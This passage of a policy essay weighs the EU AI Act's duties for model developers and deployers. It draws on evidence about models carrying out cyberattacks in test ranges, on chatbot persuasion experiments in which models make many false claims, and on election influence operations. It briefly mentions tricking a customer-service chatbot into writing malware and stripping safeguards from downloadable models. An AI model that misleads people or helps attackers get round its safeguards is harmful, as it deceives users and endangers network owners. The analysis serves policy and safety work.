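Evidence that models materially help attackers is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Models can carry out attacks in tests without human help, and several independent investigators have documented criminals and governments using models against real targets. No laboratory trial has shown anything comparable for pathogens, and nobody is known to have built a biological weapon with a model's help.

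The evidence on large-scale harm is less clear. Known victims have so far mostly lost data or had services interrupted, which is costly but usually repairable. The Code of Practice addresses more serious harm, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and there seems to be no public case of a model helping to cause a lasting failure of such infrastructure. The closest published test is Cooling Tower, an AISI range that focuses on the computers that control industrial machinery and also has no defenders. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, but the newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

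The evidence on cyberattacks already supports more than the mandatory testing that was justified for biological weapons. A developer whose model performs like Astra has good reason to restrict who can use its full abilities. A law requiring such restrictions would address a kind of misuse that investigators have already seen, though mostly with weaker models.

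## Disinformation and manipulation

Disinformation does damage only if people see it and then believe it or act on it, while malware does damage whatever its victims believe. The effects of disinformation are therefore harder to measure, and more companies have a chance to stop it before it does damage.

Disinformation is false content that somebody spreads on purpose, such as a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. Persuasion means changing what people think or do, whether with true statements or false ones. A charity's chatbot that raises money by quoting accurate figures persuades people without spreading disinformation. "Harmful manipulation", as the Code of Practice uses the term, can work through persuasion as well as deception, so it could cover a campaign in which every statement is true. The Code draws no clear line between such a campaign and ordinary electioneering.

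### How well chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, models simply told to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to rely on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

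Tailoring the argument to the person, a common fear, added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas in the British study a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model.

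About 19% of the models' claims in the British study were inaccurate, and the most persuasive settings raised that share. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. A large Llama model told to make things up produced more false claims without changing more minds. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model asked for many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

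Views of candidates in a heated election moved less. Before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people chat for about six minutes with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science News, Harris supporters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters moved 2.3 points towards Harris, but few people changed how they planned to vote. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opponents of a candidate moved about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) add in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

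*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders, which neither of the other teams did. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, a person or a model argued by text message for one of ten positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

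| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The models' lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed them down and shortened their replies. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while an unrestricted model produced 294 words in under a second. The models seem to win by making more claims, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

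In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more. The model was more than three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, which is not how they usually work.

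Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the models' influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The humans' influence on opinion was no longer detectable, and neither the models nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. These experiments show that models persuade people who agree to a long conversation, and that most of the effect of one conversation fades within months.

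### Elections and influence operations

Effects of this size have been much harder to find in real campaigns. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that AI did not have the outsized influence on the 2024 elections many had predicted, and that older research explains why. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on average on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal impact.

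The American midterms of November 2026 had far more AI content. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated ads backed by over $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that two Democrats attacked in fake videos, Abdul El-Sayed and James Talarico, both won. Their wins are weak evidence about the ads' effect, because Democrats won nearly everywhere and nobody knows how the two would have done without the videos.

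Foreign operations mostly struggled to find an audience. The security company Cyabra examined 274,000 posts about six of the races and judged that about one in nine was inauthentic. Yet real users accounted for 99.8% of all views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). Three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention on X mainly from one another.

A Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 did better. It specialises in staged videos, often using AI to replace an actor's face with somebody else's. In October 2026 a new account with few followers posted two fake videos about a Senate candidate, and 15 suspected bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos. It had roughly 857,000 views within a day, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*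 (2026). AI probably made the video cheaper to produce, but the three large accounts gave it most of its reach, and the view count does not measure how many people believed it.

The findings from elections and experiments are compatible. Most of the ads and posts were one-way messages competing with thousands of others, whereas participants in the experiments were paid to spend several minutes reading and replying to a single argument. Campaigns and covert operations have only recently begun to use chatbots for two-way conversations with voters, so past elections provide little evidence of what such conversations could achieve. Some operations may also have gone undetected.

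### Sudden harm and gradual harm

Persuasion has to succeed one person at a time, whereas a pathogen can spread from a single release without further effort. If one conversation in a hundred changed somebody's vote, which is a guess, an operation trying to shift 50,000 votes would need five million people to discuss politics with its chatbot. Each would have to talk for about a quarter of an hour if the conversations were like those in the experiments. Many would have to do so shortly before election day, since the effect fades.

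Sudden harm is still possible. A fake announcement that polling stations have moved could keep people from voting before anyone corrected it, which might decide a very close election. Harmful manipulation could also target a single official with the power to order an attack or shut down a power grid. Nobody has tested models on anything close to this, as the experiments involved ordinary people, policy opinions and a £1 bonus.

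The better-supported worry is that fakes do gradual harm. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented, and that the bigger threat is "slowly eroding their trust in institutions". An election result would not reveal this loss of trust, so the quiet midterms do not refute him. But no single developer or model would be responsible for it, and a test before release could hardly detect it. Harm that builds up this way calls more for continuing duties on whoever distributes the content than for a decision about whether to release a particular model.

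### Which risks the Code makes compulsory

Recital 110 of the AI Act includes "negative effects on democratic processes" and "the facilitation of disinformation" among its examples of systemic risk. Recitals guide how courts and officials read a law but do not impose duties, so the drafters of the Code were left to decide what developers would have to assess.

A March 2025 draft of the Code made it optional for developers to consider many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Eight politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen to object. Seven had represented the European Parliament, among them its lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, and the eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states. They called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and said that the negotiators had never intended it. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for placing a model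 in the upper tier, which depends partly on its capabilities, with the developer's duty to assess every systemic risk that an upper-tier model poses, including election manipulation.

The final Code is a compromise. Developers must assess the risk of harmful manipulation. They must also look more widely for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists harm to democratic processes among the examples. However, developers may conclude that the risks they find are not systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that this leaves a gap, because developers are unlikely in practice to examine discrimination or the mass production of false information.

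The Act's definition supports those who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks, because it requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* would prefer a broader rule but concludes that, as the law stands, the danger must be significantly greater with the most advanced models than with lesser ones. Disinformation may well fail this test. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues combined a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a program that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. The combination persuaded people at least as well as a version of GPT-4o, although training the Llama model had used less than a tenth of the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. However, the program that chose the replies was a modified GPT-4o, so the experiment does not quite show that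 a small model can do this alone. Size also helps a little, since ten times the training compute added about 1.6 points.

There are practical reasons too. Companies find the cost of vaguer risks hard to estimate, and few people can test for any of them. A duty to reduce "disinformation" would also push developers, and the officials supervising them, into the uncomfortable job of deciding which political claims are false.

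The opposing arguments are that harms to rights and democracy are more likely now than a catastrophe, and that Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights and "society as a whole" together with public safety. The Commission seems to have moved partly towards this view. When enforcement began in August 2026, it named threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four compulsory risks (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

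The Act lists the dangers the eight negotiators said it did, but, as their opponents argued, it restricts the list to those that advanced models make worse. The compromise gives up little protection against disinformation, since the compulsory category already covers deliberate campaigns aimed at large populations. It gives up more where nobody intends harm, as when a popular model keeps giving voters wrong information about candidates.

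### Labels and platforms

Two other sets of rules apply to disinformation, and neither depends on how much compute went into a model. Article 50 of the AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, divides labelling duties between the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them, called deployers. The supplier of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are talking to a machine. The supplier of a video generator must ensure that the videos it generates carry a machine-readable mark. An advertising agency that uses the generator to fake a politician's speech is a deployer and must disclose that the video is artificial. Deployers must also disclose when AI wrote text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A model developer has the supplier's duties only if it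 also offers the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

The maximum fines are the same as under the model rules, and more than 180 organisations have signed a separate voluntary code on how to comply. In the United States, which has no general rule, only 27% of the 220 AI-assisted political ads found by mid-October carried a disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) attributes missing disclaimers to a patchwork of state laws, and describes one disclaimer that did not explain what AI had changed.

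Labels help most when the deception lies in passing off a fake as real, and much less against persuasion. Participants in the American voter experiment were swayed even though they knew that an AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. An operation like Storm-1516 also has no reason to label its content. Distrust of the source may work better than labels against persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against common economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

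For content like that, the more useful law is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and to consider how their recommendation systems spread content. These duties apply whether a person, an old model or the newest one made the video. The Commission opened an investigation of X under this law in January 2026, after sexualised images made with the AI chatbot Grok appeared there.

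The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a large platform builds a model into its service. Recital 118 of the AI Act says that a platform's work under the Digital Services Act should normally count towards its duties for the model, unless the model creates significant risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* accepts this only if the platform examines the combination, because a recommendation system can carry one model's error to millions of people. A chatbot outside any large platform or search engine does not fall under the extra duties that the Digital Services Act places on those services.

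### What to ask of model developers

Developers are a poor first target for rules against disinformation in general. They do not control the influencers who spread a fake video, and someone refused by one model can make the video with another, or with actors. Developers can still stop some disinformation. OpenAI, for instance, reported in October 2026 on a covert campaign linked to Iran that had published about 100 articles under invented names. Developers can see an operation preparing its material and platforms cannot, so it makes sense to require developers to look for such misuse and report it. The evidence does not support requiring them to withhold a model because it is persuasive.

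They are much more responsible for what their own chatbots tell people. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies behind the popular ones already have the audience that covert operations lack. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could sway a public debate by choosing which positions their models will defend. The eight negotiators had a similar case in mind when they wrote of developers adopting "more extreme political positions". A platform's rules would not apply to a private conversation with a chatbot, and a label would only confirm that the user was talking to a machine.

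The Code's category of harmful manipulation could cover a developer that slanted its own model. But the Code relies heavily on developers to assess themselves, and a company that slanted its model on purpose would be unlikely to report it. Outside evaluators could check for slant by asking a model the same political questions before and after each update and publishing the differences.

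## Developer or deployer: what each owes and who can prevent the harm

Developers are responsible for what their own chatbots tell people, but many people use a model through a product that one company built and another runs. In those cases, whom the law should bind depends partly on who could have prevented the harm. The second premise of the case for binding duties is that developers can prevent some harm that deployers cannot.

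### The duties side by side

The Act assigns duties by role, and a company with several roles has the duties of each.

| Role | Main duties | Start date | Supervisor | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
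| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus testing, reducing systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | As above | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions, design for human oversight, accuracy, security, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | National authority, or the AI Office if the same company or group made the model (with exceptions) | €15 million or 3% |
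| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following the instructions, trained overseers, suitable input data, monitoring, logs, incident reports, telling people affected; for some, a fundamental rights assessment | As for providers of high-risk systems | National authority, unless the deployer is in the same group as a provider that the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3%; member states set the penalty for skipping the rights assessment |
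| Deployer of any other system | Supporting staff's AI literacy, labelling deepfakes and some published text, avoiding banned practices | 2 February 2025; labelling from 2 August 2026 | As for deployers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% for labelling, €35 million or 7% for banned practices |

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules or the model rules is normally €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small and mid-sized firms face the lower figure under the high-risk rules, but not under the model rules. A software firm with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000 over a faulty high-risk system but, in theory, up to €15 million if it is the provider of a model.

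The maximum fines are similar, but the duties differ. The provider of a model with systemic risk must find out what the model could do for anyone who gets access to it. The provider of a high-risk system must show that one product works properly for one stated purpose, and the deployer must use it according to its instructions.

Article 26 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to use some judgement of their own. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions must stop using it and tell the supplier and the national authority. It must report any serious incident immediately,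 first to the provider.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights assessment before first using the system. The assessment describes which people the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance. Other private employers do not have to complete an assessment, even if they use AI to sort thousands of job applications.

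### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit by 16 months, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year. According to the recitals, the postponement was needed because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

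The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the amendment did not change the enforcement date for model providers. These companies have had binding duties since August 2025, 28 months before the first duties for high-risk systems begin. Under the original timetable, the gap was one year.

Some products will stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer. The rules apply to a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, one unit lawfully sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A firm could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years, and neither the firm nor its customers would have the high-risk duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

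The amendment also weakened a duty that applies to both developers and deployers. They used to have to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop it, and need not guarantee any particular level.

The amendment abolished the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act. According to its recitals, providers should be able to rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. This change helps model providers that signed the Code of Practice.

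### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the much heavier duties of a provider of a high-risk system without selling anything. *Article 25*, from the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service for companies, lists the three ways this can happen.

One way to become the provider of a high-risk system is to put one's own name or trademark on a system already on the market. A hospital that put its own name on a triage tool it had bought would become the tool's provider, although the hospital and the supplier can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.

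A deployer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Installing the supplier's planned updates would not count, but retraining the triage tool on the hospital's own records might, if the supplier had never assessed such retraining.

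The third way to become a provider, and the easiest to do by accident, is to change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a personnel manager buys an all-purpose chatbot, writes instructions for ranking job applicants and has the whole department use them. The chatbot's supplier never offered it for hiring, so the manager's company has changed its purpose and owes all the duties in the third row of the table as well as those in the fourth. It is unclear from the text whether pasting in a few CVs on one afternoon would also count as changing the purpose.

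Once this happens, the original supplier no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendment, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The personnel manager's company would then have to assess a product whose workings it cannot examine, so it would probably have to stop.

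A separate rule requires a firm that builds a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies a component, and the amended text explicitly mentions AI models. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not of general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule therefore requires the developer of a freely downloadable model to make a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on it, including firms it has never heard of. It is hard to see how this could work. Since the amendment, failing to make such an agreement or to help a new provider can lead to the fines in the table.

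### A hospital with a triage tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, based on what they say on arrival. A software firm built the tool on a model licensed from a large developer. The Act lists emergency triage among the sensitive uses, so the high-risk rules apply from December 2027. The tool may also be a medical device, and the rules for those start later, but a system in both categories would seem to face the earlier date.

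Suppose the tool ranks people with chest pain too low when they describe it in a regional dialect. The model's developer could have trained the model on more dialect, but had no particular reason to expect that heart patients would depend on it. The software firm knew the tool's purpose and should have tested it with people like those who come to emergency departments. The hospital will probably be the first to notice the problem, when nurses start overruling the tool, and it can switch the tool off the same day.

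Teichmann similarly argues that a hospital can check a diagnostic tool against its own patients and foresee that doctors might rely on it too much, whereas the model's developer cannot do this for every customer. The duties in the table roughly follow this division. The software firm must test and document the tool. The hospital must have trained people oversee it, tell patients that it is in use, and complete a rights assessment if it is a public body or provides a public service.

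However, what the hospital learns may never reach the model's developer. Article 26 requires the hospital to report a serious incident to the software firm and the national authority, but not to the company that trained the model. If the same weakness in the model caused failures in forty products across Europe, the authorities could easily record forty unrelated faults. The European Commission has opened a channel for firms that build on a model to report alleged breaches of the law by its developer, but a weakness in handling dialect is not obviously a breach.

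### A firm that fine-tunes a model for recruitment

Suppose a recruitment firm downloads a model, fine-tunes it on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and uses the result to rank applicants. The fine-tuning uses far too little computation to make the firm the provider of a new model. But the firm has developed an AI system and put it into service under its own name, so it is the provider of a high-risk system under Article 3, and Article 25 isn't needed to make it one. The firm is also the deployer, so from December 2027 it must both carry out the conformity assessment and follow its own instructions for use.

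If the system prefers men because the firm's recruiters used to prefer men, the fault comes from the firm's data. The developer never saw that data, so it could not have removed the bias in advance. The firm can look for the bias, and the 2026 amendment makes this somewhat easier. Providers of high-risk systems could already, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as applicants' ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models.

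The firm must also tell applicants that it uses the system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation, a right that appears in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The developer's duties for models with systemic risk would contribute almost nothing here, because tests of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid are little help in judging how it ranks accountants.

The model's developer can also contribute to unfair hiring. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that biases in the original training data increase discrimination "irrespective of what product developers do". That is too strong, because a firm can test the rankings and correct them. But a firm that starts from a biased model has more to correct, and it may not know what to look for.

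### A criminal with access to a programming interface

Suppose a criminal opens an account with a developer, pays for access to its programming interface, and writes a program that uses the model to find ways into hospital networks. He plans to lock the hospitals' files and demand money.

A criminal who uses AI to break into networks and extort victims may well be a deployer under the AI Act. He uses AI under his own authority, and extortion is hardly a "personal non-professional activity", which the definition excludes. As a deployer, he would have to support the AI literacy of the people working with him and label any deepfakes he makes. The Act does not list breaking into networks as a high-risk use or a banned practice. Criminal law already forbids it, and a fine for poor record-keeping will not deter someone who is willing to risk prison.

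He deals directly with the developer, with no software firm or employer in between. The developer runs the model on its own servers and receives every request, so it can refuse his requests, check who he is, notice a pattern across several accounts and shut those accounts down. Only the duties in the table's second row are about this.

Other companies can help prevent the harm if a criminal reaches the model through their product, for instance by tricking a bank's customer-service tool into writing malware. The software firm that supplies the tool could limit it to banking questions, and the bank could report strange conversations. Both have a reason to do this, because they pay for the computing he uses. But he can choose the least protected product built on the model, so care by most of these companies would not stop him.

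### What the developer can do that others cannot

Teichmann proposes four criteria for dividing duties along the chain: who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits from the technology, and who has the skill and resources to act. The benefit criterion is a good guide to who should pay for precautions, but it is irrelevant to who can take them. The second premise therefore depends on the other three criteria, which amount to control, information and the cost of prevention.

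Developers have more control over a model than the companies that deploy it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted attempts to get around its safeguards much better than an earlier model did. Few if any deployers could have made that change, because a company that rents access to a model cannot freely alter its parameters. A deployer can add a filter, which helps against misuse by its own customers but not by someone who reaches the model through a separate account.

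The developer also knows things its customers do not, because it has the training records and can test a version of the model without safeguards. Berkeley researchers' guidance for developers, which Teichmann cites, says that developers are "in a better position" than companies further down the chain to deal with unexpected behaviour in a model. The Act's transparency duties can pass on part of this knowledge, but they cannot provide a small firm with specialist staff such as virologists.

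The Future of Life Institute stresses this point about small firms. During the November 2023 dispute over self-regulation, it warned that without law, developers would pass the burden to companies that know less about the models. It says the European Digital SME Alliance had raised the same concern on behalf of 45,000 businesses. Neither the institute nor Teichmann measures how much testing small firms do, and there seems to be no good public figure. But a small firm cannot repeat an evaluation that needs weeks of specialist work and a version of the model it is not allowed to access.

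Lawyers and economists often assign responsibility for a harm to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose 500 firms each offer a product that runs on the same model, and a weakness in the model lets users get working malware from any of the products. The developer could remove the weakness through further training for €2 million. Otherwise, each firm would have to spend €40,000 on its own filter, or €20 million in total. With these invented figures, fixing the model is cheaper whenever more than 50 products share the weakness. It would also be safer, because an attacker needs only one of the 500 firms to have built a poor filter.

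The same calculation can favour making deployers responsible. If the weakness matters in only three products, as the trouble with dialect might, three firms can deal with it for €120,000. Making the developer do the work instead would waste most of the money spent on retraining the model.

The best reason to accept the second premise is that deployers usually could not stop catastrophic misuse even if they spent somewhat more trying. Deployers' duties are designed for people who want to obey the law. Article 26 sets out how a hospital or bank should use a system safely. A person who wants to make a pathogen or break into a water company will not follow the instructions for use, and there may be no other deployer involved.

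Developers are not the only ones who can prevent such attacks. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order, and a water company can repair its software. These precautions are worth having whether or not anyone regulates models, and some may well be cheaper. The premise still holds, because it compares developers only with deployers, but lawmakers should take these other defences into account when deciding how much to demand of developers.

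### Where the developer's control ends

Harm often depends on circumstances that a developer cannot foresee. Teichmann points out that under the Act, a general-purpose model becomes part of a high-risk system only when someone uses it for a sensitive purpose. A developer whose model summarises text accurately 98% of the time cannot say whether that is good enough without knowing whether the text is a restaurant review or a patient's list of allergies.

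This is a good objection to making developers responsible for every bad result, which the Act does not do. It is weaker against duties to prevent catastrophic misuse, because a developer can find out whether its model can be used to attack hospitals without knowing which hospital a criminal will choose. Context still matters to some extent, since the same answer about growing a virus may help either a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, and the developer cannot always tell which of them is asking. Checking the identity of people who want the most sensitive help can reduce the problem, but the checks will delay some honest researchers and fail to catch everyone who is dishonest.

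Downloadable models are a more serious difficulty. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can no longer cut off a user's access, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Teichmann gives this loss of control as the reason for the Act's lighter rules on open models, and says that the burden then moves to whoever uses the model. That is reasonable when the user is a recruitment firm, but an attacker will ignore the burden.

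The Act accepts the argument only in part. Its lighter documentation rules for open models do not cover those with systemic risk. That seems right, because the developer decides whether to publish a model and what to leave out of its training data. The developer of a downloadable model can therefore prevent harm that nobody else can, but only before publication.

A third objection is that heavy duties for developers may make deployers careless. A bank that believes the EU has checked a model may not check its own use of it. Teichmann warns that if only providers had obligations, deployers might use AI recklessly because "it was certified by the provider". He gives this as a reason to put duties on both, as the Act does. Nobody approves a general-purpose model before its release, so the Act also gives the bank nothing it could reasonably mistake for a certificate of fitness.

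The 2026 amendment has nevertheless produced something like the situation he warns of. Until December 2027 the law binds the developers of models, while companies that use AI to hire people or grant loans have no duties under the high-risk rules. Rules on discrimination and data protection still apply to these companies, but one that wanted to leave everything to its supplier could do so more easily in this period than legislators intended. The remedy would be to keep to the new dates. Relaxing developers' duties would not make the companies that use AI more careful.

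A supplier can also take less care if it expects its customers to carry the responsibility, though this opposite danger gets less attention. Article 25 lets a supplier arrange this. If its terms of use forbid customers to turn the product into a high-risk system, it no longer has a duty to help those who do so anyway. The prohibition may be sincere, but it takes only one sentence to add, so many suppliers will probably include it.

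### Which duties prevent which harms

The AI Act can guard against help with pathogens and attacks on networks mainly through the developer's duties. The danger comes from the model's abilities and is much the same whichever product gives access to them. The person who causes the harm is the one using the model. The developer's duties are also the Act's main protection against the theft of a model's parameters, because only those who store the parameters can prevent it. Adding to the duties of hospitals and employers would not make any of these harms noticeably less likely.

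The duties of deployers, and of the firms that build high-risk systems, matter most when an honest organisation makes bad decisions with AI. If a recruitment firm trains a system on its own prejudiced decisions, or a nurse stops questioning the triage tool, the problem starts in one workplace and can be fixed there. The high-risk rules mostly address cases like these, so delaying them until 2027 and 2028 leaves a gap that the model rules do not fill.

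Preventing some harms takes both the developer and the deployer. A model may carry a medical error or a bias into every product built on it. The developer can reduce the problem in all those products at once, but each deployer has to catch what remains. This works only if reports of failures reach the developer, and the Act does more to get information from developers to deployers than the reverse.

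The new ban on sexual deepfakes shows how a law can divide responsibility for one harm between providers and deployers. From 2 December 2026 it covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and a parallel ban covers material showing child sexual abuse. The European Parliament and Council set different tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban if it built the system to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, which could include refusal training and filters. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system to make such material, so an advertising agency that gets an indecent image by accident has not broken it.

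The division is sensible because each side answers for what it controls, the provider for safeguards and the deployer for its own purpose. A man at home who makes fake pictures of his neighbour is not a deployer, because his use is private. Criminal law may punish him afterwards, but only the company that supplied the tool has a duty under the AI Act to stop him beforehand.

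## Law or self-regulation

The third premise of the case for binding duties is that developers will not reliably take precautions unless the law requires them to. If they would, a law would not be justified merely because a developer may be able to prevent harm that nobody else can. Three EU governments doubted the premise in 2023 and proposed codes of conduct. Companies have since kept some promises and broken or withdrawn others, and there are now enough cases to test it.

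### Four arrangements

A rule for developers can take four forms, which differ in who can change the rule and what happens to a company that breaks it.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can change it | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | Criticism, and perhaps lost staff or customers |
| A voluntary pledge | The promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 | The government and the companies, though any company can walk away | The same |
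| A code backed by law | The Code of Practice | Independent experts and the Commission | The company must show the AI Office another adequate way of meeting its legal duties |
| A direct legal duty | Article 55 of the AI Act | EU lawmakers | Orders and fines |

The AI Act combines direct duties with a code of practice. The Code relies partly on company policy, because each signatory with a model in the upper tier writes its own safety framework. A company can abandon a purely voluntary policy, but it must keep this framework for as long as it remains a signatory.

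### The dispute of November 2023

The European Parliament's version of the Act, from June 2023, imposed duties on the developers of every foundation model, whatever its risk. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes how Parliament then compromised. By 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to a tiered approach, with stricter duties only for the most powerful models. On 5 November, Spain, which then chaired the Council, presented a draft that required documentation from all developers. Those with the most powerful models would also need audits and an assessment of systemic risks.

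France, Germany and Italy then came out against any such rules. At a meeting on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), the Parliament's team walked out early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said he would have given the Act at most a 10% chance at that moment, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a joint paper of 18 November 2023, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They supported comprehensive regulation of AI systems but argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". On this view, a model does no harm until somebody uses it, for example to refuse loans, and the law should regulate that use. For the models themselves, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory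 self-regulation through codes of conduct".

The mandatory part was a model card, which describes a model's size, intended use and limits, and the results of bias studies and adversarial testing. A new governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could introduce sanctions after an impact assessment.

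It was never quite clear how mandatory the code was. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, Reuters understood it as voluntary to join but binding on those who joined. The joint paper, however, required a model card for every foundation model. It also opposed having two tiers, partly because the governments feared that customers would trust the smaller European developers less if the code bound only the large, mostly American ones.

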